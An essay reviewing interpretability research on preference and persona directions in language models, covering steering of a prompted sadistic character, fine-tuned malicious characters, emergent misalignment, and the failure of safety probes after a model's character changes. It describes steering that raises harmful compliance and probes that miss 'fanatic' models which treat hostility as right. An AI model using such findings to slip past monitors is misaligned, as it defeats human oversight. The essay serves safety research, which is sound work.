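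Gilg and colleagues chose self-reflection questions partly because they contain nothing to refuse, but their own example shows that the model can still refuse the role. On harmful requests, the same strength of steering raised compliance from 0% to 95% for Kross but only to 45% for the Assistant. They conclude that the character changes first and the compliance follows from that change. The gap could equally arise because the Kross prompt calls for harm and the steering vector weakens refusals, and the two effects add up. Comparing only conversations in which the unsteered model already accepts the role would help distinguish these explanations.

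If Gemma plays Kross in some choices and reverts to the Assistant in others, the utilities attributed to Kross are a blend of the two characters' utilities, and both −0.146 and +0.243 describe that blend.

### Wanting or complying

The vector may track whether a task fits the prompt rather than what the character wants. Kross's prompt calls for cruelty and the mathematician's calls for proofs, so a direction that measured fit with the prompt would appear to track both characters' preferences without representing them.

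Gilg and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that steering can make Gemma choose a task that goes against its persona prompt. That counts against the idea that the vector just makes the model more obedient. It is weaker evidence against the idea that each task gets a score for how well it matches the prompt, because raising a task's score would make the model treat it as a match even when it isn't.

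The evidence from the Assistant is stronger. The Assistant has no persona prompt to comply with, yet the vector predicts and controls its choices, and steering changes its stance and its stated willingness to help. The cheese experiments support the same conclusion, since "You adore cheese" states a taste and gives no order.

Other results favor the objection. One of the lying prompts only instructs the model to state the opposite of every factual claim, with no mention of enjoying lies, and it reversed Gemma's truth scores too. The results also don't rule out a broader form of the objection, that the vector measures how well something suits the character the model is playing, whether that character comes from a prompt or from post-training.

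For Kross, the tasks that suit his character are almost the same as the tasks he wants to do. The two differ more for characters who act against their tastes. Researchers could describe an accountant who loathes spreadsheets but always does them first because her colleagues depend on her. She would choose the spreadsheet task, and it would suit her character. If the preference vector still scored the task low, it would be tracking something closer to liking, whereas if it scored the task high, "preference" would be only a loose description of what it tracks.

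### Truth changes places too

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found similar reversals for truth and ethics, also in Gemma-3-27B. They fitted a direction that separates right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Then they told the model it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers. On new questions, the wrong answers scored higher than the right ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

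Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked which answer the situation called for, a concern much like the compliance objection. So they fitted a new direction with opposite-day examples included, which forced true answers to the same end whether or not the game was being played. The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, wrong answers about chakras scored above right ones, while answers about general science scored roughly as before.

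In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores shift back and forth with the side Gemma is taking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play. They doubt that the model's knowledge changes, since knowledge shouldn't alternate from one message to the next.

Replaying a conversation that another model had written had about the same effect as replaying one the model had written itself. But when the model had only told a story, such as one about a civilization inside the sun, the scores changed much less. The effect seems to depend on the conversation already containing replies in the role. This may be why harm scores reversed at the end of Kross's replies and not before them, though the two studies used different directions.

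The reversals were also somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little change, so persona experiments on small models may miss the effect.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction just before the answer that pushed Gemma towards "yes". After the conversation about chakras, the same push moved it towards "no", while after the conversation about consciousness it still moved it towards "yes". With the preference vector, an upward push favored a task for all six characters. The effect could easily have reversed for some of them, so its consistency is better evidence for a shared axis than it would be if directions always kept their effects.

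Research on truth also shows how a model can play a character while keeping track of the facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models personas with historically different worldviews and found that their internal representations of truth shifted only partway. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes, and many missed falsehoods that a model told while playing someone who rejects the facts. The paper's new probe did separate true from false during role-play. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes for one kind of truth did poorly when the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, but a probe trained on every kind did well.

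Researchers could look for the same thing in preferences by training a probe to predict the Assistant's utilities from Gemma's activations while it plays Kross. If the probe worked on unfamiliar topics and did clearly better than a text encoder, Gemma would still be representing what the Assistant would want, even while choosing as a sadist. Adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations on a task would show whether that representation makes Kross more likely to choose the task, less likely, or neither.

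## Does the shared axis survive when a character is trained into the weights?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what each layer does to the residual stream. Gemma therefore has to play Damien Kross with its existing weights. Further training changes the weights, which gives a model more ways to acquire a sadist's tastes.

Training could alter earlier layers so that scams score high on the Assistant's preference axis, or alter later layers so that the model picks the option with the lower score. It could also build a new representation of what the sadist likes and leave the old axis with no influence on choices. Prompted characters could work in similar ways, but a prompt can't change the later layers' weights.

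Training also shifts a model's activations in general, so a probe fitted before training may be less accurate afterwards even if the model still represents preferences the same way.

### A malicious Llama and a sadistic Qwen

Gilg and colleagues tested malicious characters trained into the weights of two models and got conflicting results. The first was Llama-3.1-8B, for which other researchers had published eleven characters made with Open Character Training. As *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* explains, the trainers write a short constitution for a character and have another model answer in that character's voice. They use direct preference optimization to make the original model favor those answers over its own, then fine-tune it on in-character self-descriptions. Ten of the characters are fairly harmless, such as a sarcastic one and a poetic one, and the eleventh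 hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to the original Llama's choices and applied it to each character's activations. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the malicious character's utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original's utilities but +0.25 with the probe's predictions. These figures are almost the same as those for Kross in Gemma (−0.146 and +0.243), though no prompt described the Llama character.

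The +0.25 comes from whichever of five layers worked best for that character. With this many tasks, choosing the best of five layers would add only about 0.04 by chance, so sampling noise can't explain the change of sign. But the result may hold at only some layers.

Gilg and colleagues trained their own sadist from Qwen-3.5-122B by supervised fine-tuning on 1,485 examples. Half were a sadist's replies, and half were medical and financial answers of a kind that causes emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow type of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in general. Betley and colleagues had found this effect after training models to write insecure code.

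The new character was convincing. It picked the harmful task in 78% of test pairs and refused 4% of the time. Harmful requests were among its favorite topics, and mathematics was its least favorite. It did about as well as the original model on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

A probe fitted to the Assistant predicted the Assistant's utilities at 0.94 and the sadist's at −0.10. A probe fitted to the sadist predicted the sadist's utilities at 0.71 and the Assistant's at +0.05. For prompted characters in Gemma, a probe fitted to one character typically predicted another's utilities at 0.4 to 0.7.

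Either probe would be useless for predicting the other character's choices. It is harder to tell whether the axis stopped following the character, because Gilg and colleagues don't report how the sadist's utilities correlate with the Assistant's. In Gemma and Llama, the evidence for a shared axis was that the probe correlated better with a character's utilities than the Assistant's utilities did. If the Qwen probe still tracked only the Assistant's evaluations, its correlation with the sadist's utilities should be about 0.94 times the unreported correlation. The table tries three possible values for the unreported correlation.

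| Correlation between the two sets of utilities (invented) | Expected if the probe tracks only the Assistant | Measured | Shift towards the sadist |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.09 | −0.10 | None |
| −0.3 | −0.28 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| −0.5 | −0.47 | −0.10 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the shift is as large as it was for Kross in Gemma. The sadist's ranking of topics was roughly the reverse of the Assistant's, so a strongly negative correlation is plausible. The result in Qwen could therefore mean anything from no sharing to about as much as in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues already have data that could settle this.

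The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training. Gilg and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the sadist's prompt when they measured its utilities and activations. They don't report how well the Assistant's probe predicts a sadist's utilities in Qwen with the prompt alone. In their harm experiment, Kross's prompt narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks in Qwen without reversing it. So some of the weak transfer may come from Qwen rather than the fine-tuning.

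### Model size, training method or a bad probe

Poor probes are the least likely explanation for the difference. The sadist's probe is worse than the Assistant's (0.71 compared with 0.94), but this would only reduce a typical transfer of 0.4–0.7 to about 0.3–0.5. Transfer in the other direction used the Assistant's probe, which is the better one. Noise in the sadist's utilities can't have hidden a strong relationship, because the sadist's own probe predicted them at 0.71.

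Gilg and colleagues suggest that model size may matter. A smaller model might have to represent the preferences of many characters along the same few directions, while a larger one has room for separate directions. Prieto and colleagues' tiny networks behaved somewhat like this, since they stopped storing features as opposites once they had enough dimensions. But the three models also come from different families, and Qwen is the only mixture-of-experts model among them. One large model and two smaller ones are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

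The training methods also differed, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives some reason to think this matters. It used several methods to give Llama-3.3-70B new characters, then measured how far false statements moved towards "true" in the model's internal representations. On its scale, 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. It also tested the model's commitment by presenting a false claim as something the model had said and asking whether it was sure.

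| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on a character's answers | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The first two concern beliefs held by historical figures, such as the idea that light travels through an ether. The shift in the last row concerns falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators, and the 56% covers a wider range of claims. Still, supervised fine-tuning gave the model a convincing character and barely changed its representation of truth, while the other two methods changed both its behavior and its representation.

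If preferences work the same way, the Llama character was trained in a way that changes what an axis represents. Training a model only to copy a sadist's replies might leave the Assistant's evaluations in place and change how the model uses them. The Assistant's probe would then correlate negatively with the sadist's utilities, as it did in Qwen. But half of Qwen's training examples were of the kind that moved the representation of truth most, so the training method doesn't clearly predict the Qwen result.

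Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction in Llama-3.3-70B by roughly 55 degrees (a cosine of about 0.58). A similar rotation of the preference vector could make a probe fitted before training less accurate, but probably not useless. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four models trained only to predict text, then applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model trained from each. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the chance that a probe scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one changed by at most 2.7 percentage points on the main set of prompts.

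The geometry makes this less surprising. If two classes lie a distance *d* apart and the line between them rotates by an angle θ, an old probe still measures a separation of

*d* × cos θ

At an angle of 35 degrees, an old probe should keep 82% of the separation, and at 55 degrees it should keep 57%. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept even more than that. However, none of Tsatsos's models had learned to play a villain, and these results are about recognizing harm, which is different from liking it.

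A better experiment would train the same sadistic character into Gemma and Qwen, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by Open Character Training, and compare each result with a prompted version in the same model. The researchers could correct for a general rotation by matching activations on neutral text before and after training. They would also need to steer the trained characters, since so far they have steered only prompted ones. The current evidence from trained characters shows what a direction predicts but not whether it affects choices.

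### Training signals with the wrong sign

Researchers can reverse a model's behavior without knowing anything about its axes. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model on human preferences when a bug in their code flipped the sign of the reward. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a term that controls how far the model drifts from its original way of writing. As a result, the model wrote natural language while optimizing for negative sentiment. The paper describes its output as "maximally bad".

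The bug reversed a signal from outside the model, and we can't tell from the output whether the model's internal good-bad axis also flipped. The model could have changed which texts scored high, changed how it used the scores, or learned to write bad text without using any such axis.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a more recent reversal in a reward model, a network that scores other models' answers during training. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from. One possible reason is that a reward model reduces each answer to a single score, so a change in how it calculates that score can affect every domain at once, while a language model has more ways to fit the same examples.

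Emergent misalignment seems to involve more than one change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four models before and after training on bad behavior. Training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering single features made normal models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and made misaligned models behave almost normally.

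The increase in villain features and the decrease in Assistant features could reflect two systems or a single movement from "assistant" to "villain" along one axis, because ordinary sparse autoencoders split one signed axis into two features. Models that showed one change without the other would be better evidence of two systems.

There is evidence that training can make a model behave harmfully without changing how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on six narrow kinds of bad behavior, including insecure code and risky financial advice. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned, while others still identified as aligned AI systems. A single switch from "good assistant" to "evil character" would have changed both behavior and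 self-description.

### Is "evil" minus "good"?

Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed persona vectors, which are difference directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They found these directions by comparing a model's replies to prompts that bring out a trait with its replies to prompts that suppress it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers can add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The model then doesn't have to move as far in that direction to fit the training data, and so doesn't learn the trait. If this works for evil, bad training examples act partly by pushing a model along a direction it already has.

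An evil vector represents a kind of character, while a preference vector represents what suits the current character. Steering Gemma up the preference vector made Kross crueler but didn't make the Assistant evil at all, so the preference vector can't just be the evil vector with its sign reversed. A separate scale of character, from evil to good, could still exist.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, looked at opposing traits in Qwen2.5-7B. They built ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of personality, such as "dependable" and "careless" for conscientiousness. They report strongly negative cosines between the two ends of a dimension, and discuss several other pairs in detail:

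| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |
| Calm and dependable | +0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | +0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | +0.601 |

The method partly builds in the opposition between two ends of a dimension. For "consistent", the prompts that bring out the trait ask for traditional approaches, and the prompts that suppress it ask for innovative ones. If the prompts for "inventive" are the same two sets swapped, the cosine between the two trait directions is −1 whatever the model does, as it is for good and bad directions measured from their joint mean.

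The pairs in the table come from different dimensions and are more informative. They don't fit a simple scale from good to bad, because being outgoing is usually good and being nervous is usually bad, yet both vectors point roughly the same way as "careless". A scale from composed to excitable would fit better, so the shared axis would be closer to arousal than to valence.

Steering also gives reason to doubt that opposing traits are mirror images. A language model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly Qwen's replies showed each trait, and its ratings agreed well with human experts' ratings.

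| Trait | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 |

Subtracting the compassion vector lowered compassion by 19 points, but adding the self-interest vector raised self-interest by only 5. Being less compassionate may therefore not be the same as being selfish. The vectors could also differ in length, which might explain the gap. Researchers would need to measure how selfish the model sounds when they subtract the compassion vector.

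Feng and colleagues think that safety training makes self-interest hard to bring out, but it didn't do the same for carelessness. Undesirable traits can also have opposite effects. Adding "careless" raised the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply from 25.3% to 29.1%, while adding "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%, even though their vectors have a cosine of +0.601.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) audited 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as "natural" if the model already showed it strongly, "steerable" if it was weak until its steering vector was added, and "intractable" if the usual method couldn't bring it out. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models' default behavior excludes, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

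The difference between defaults and excluded traits is partly a ceiling effect, because a trait that already scores 90 can't rise by 40 points. Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically steer in the negative direction, which would have shown whether weakening a default brings out its opposite. Their results for pairs of traits are harder to explain as a ceiling effect. They added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 40 pairs, both traits were much weaker than when steered alone, and in all 40, both traits were steerable and neither was a default. If excluded traits were just defaults with the sign reversed, there would be no obvious reason for them to interfere with each other.

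gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to calculate a vector for "evil", so Zeng and colleagues got the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to put completing tasks ahead of honesty and consent. When they added it to the original model, the average rating for evil reached 61.6 out of 100, though replies varied enormously and the model's written reasoning sometimes led it away from an evil reply. This suggests that training a different character into the weights did not create the direction for evil from nothing, although it doesn't show that the two models share a preference axis.

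Kross's preferences are another reason to treat evil as more than the absence of good. The slacker, rather than the Assistant, is the character whose utilities are most opposed to his, with a correlation of −0.27. The slacker's least favorite tasks include elaborate requests for help with hijacking accounts and election fraud, presumably because they are a lot of work. Refusing to help with anything and eagerly helping people do harm are both opposites of being helpful, so a model needs more than a positive or negative sign to represent the difference between them.

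### Monitoring a model after its character changes

Developers want to use probes to detect dangerous behavior that a model's replies don't reveal. A probe fitted to one character can fail on another in at least two ways. When Gemma plays Kross, harmful tasks can score above harmless ones, so a monitor that treated low scores as a warning would flag the wrong tasks. In the fine-tuned Qwen sadist, the same kind of score barely predicted the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues warn that probes for deception could fail similarly, since researchers fit them to particular characters and a model might deceive people while playing a very different one.

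*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) studies models that treat bad conduct as right. Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model to give hostile replies to questions about one ordinary topic. The "Liar" learned only the hostile replies. The "Fanatic" first learned to write a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user. The two behaved almost identically, giving hostile replies to 97% and 95% of questions on the topic.

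Haralambiev used probes to look for signs that a model is in conflict with its own standards. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, one probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original model 33%. He concludes that probes detect conflict rather than bad values. On the preference axis, hostility would score high for the Fanatic, so there would be no conflict for such a probe to detect.

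The experiment supports a narrower claim, because "believing" overstates what the training achieved. In somewhat earlier layers, the probe flagged even the harmless original 83% of the time, so it isn't a reliable detector. Another probe, applied just after the Fanatic had written its justification, gave it a score of 10.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of deception and 1 of honesty. That is far outside the normal range, and a monitor that flagged extreme scores in both directions would have caught it. When the Fanatic read a justification that someone else had written, the probe did flag it.

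Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict which inputs will trigger bad behavior if the trigger is as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. But the trigger in his experiment was a single topic, which is easy to predict, so the proof applies more to a possible future model than to the Fanatic.

Harm probes may be more likely than preference probes to keep working after retraining. Tsatsos's harm probes still worked after ordinary post-training, and Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed how it represented harm. A monitor could raise an alarm when a task scores high for harm and the model also seems to favor it. The harm probes would need to improve first, since Tsatsos's flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The preference probe would have to be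 one that still works on the current character.

More varied training data should help with that. In Gemma, probes fitted to four characters predicted an unseen character much better than probes fitted to only one. Similarly, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* reduces the activations to the few directions along which characters differ most, then fits probes for deception and sycophancy in that smaller space. These probes worked better on unfamiliar datasets than probes fitted to the raw activations. Neither result shows that a probe would still work after a new character is trained into the weights.

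Developers can check this by measuring a retrained model's choices again and comparing them with the old probe's predictions. The check should work on a fanatic, which has no reason to hide what it prefers. It may also work on some models that conceal their aims. Llama's malicious character had learned to disguise harmful advice as help, but its choices between tasks still revealed its malice, because the utilities measured from them were opposed to the original model's.
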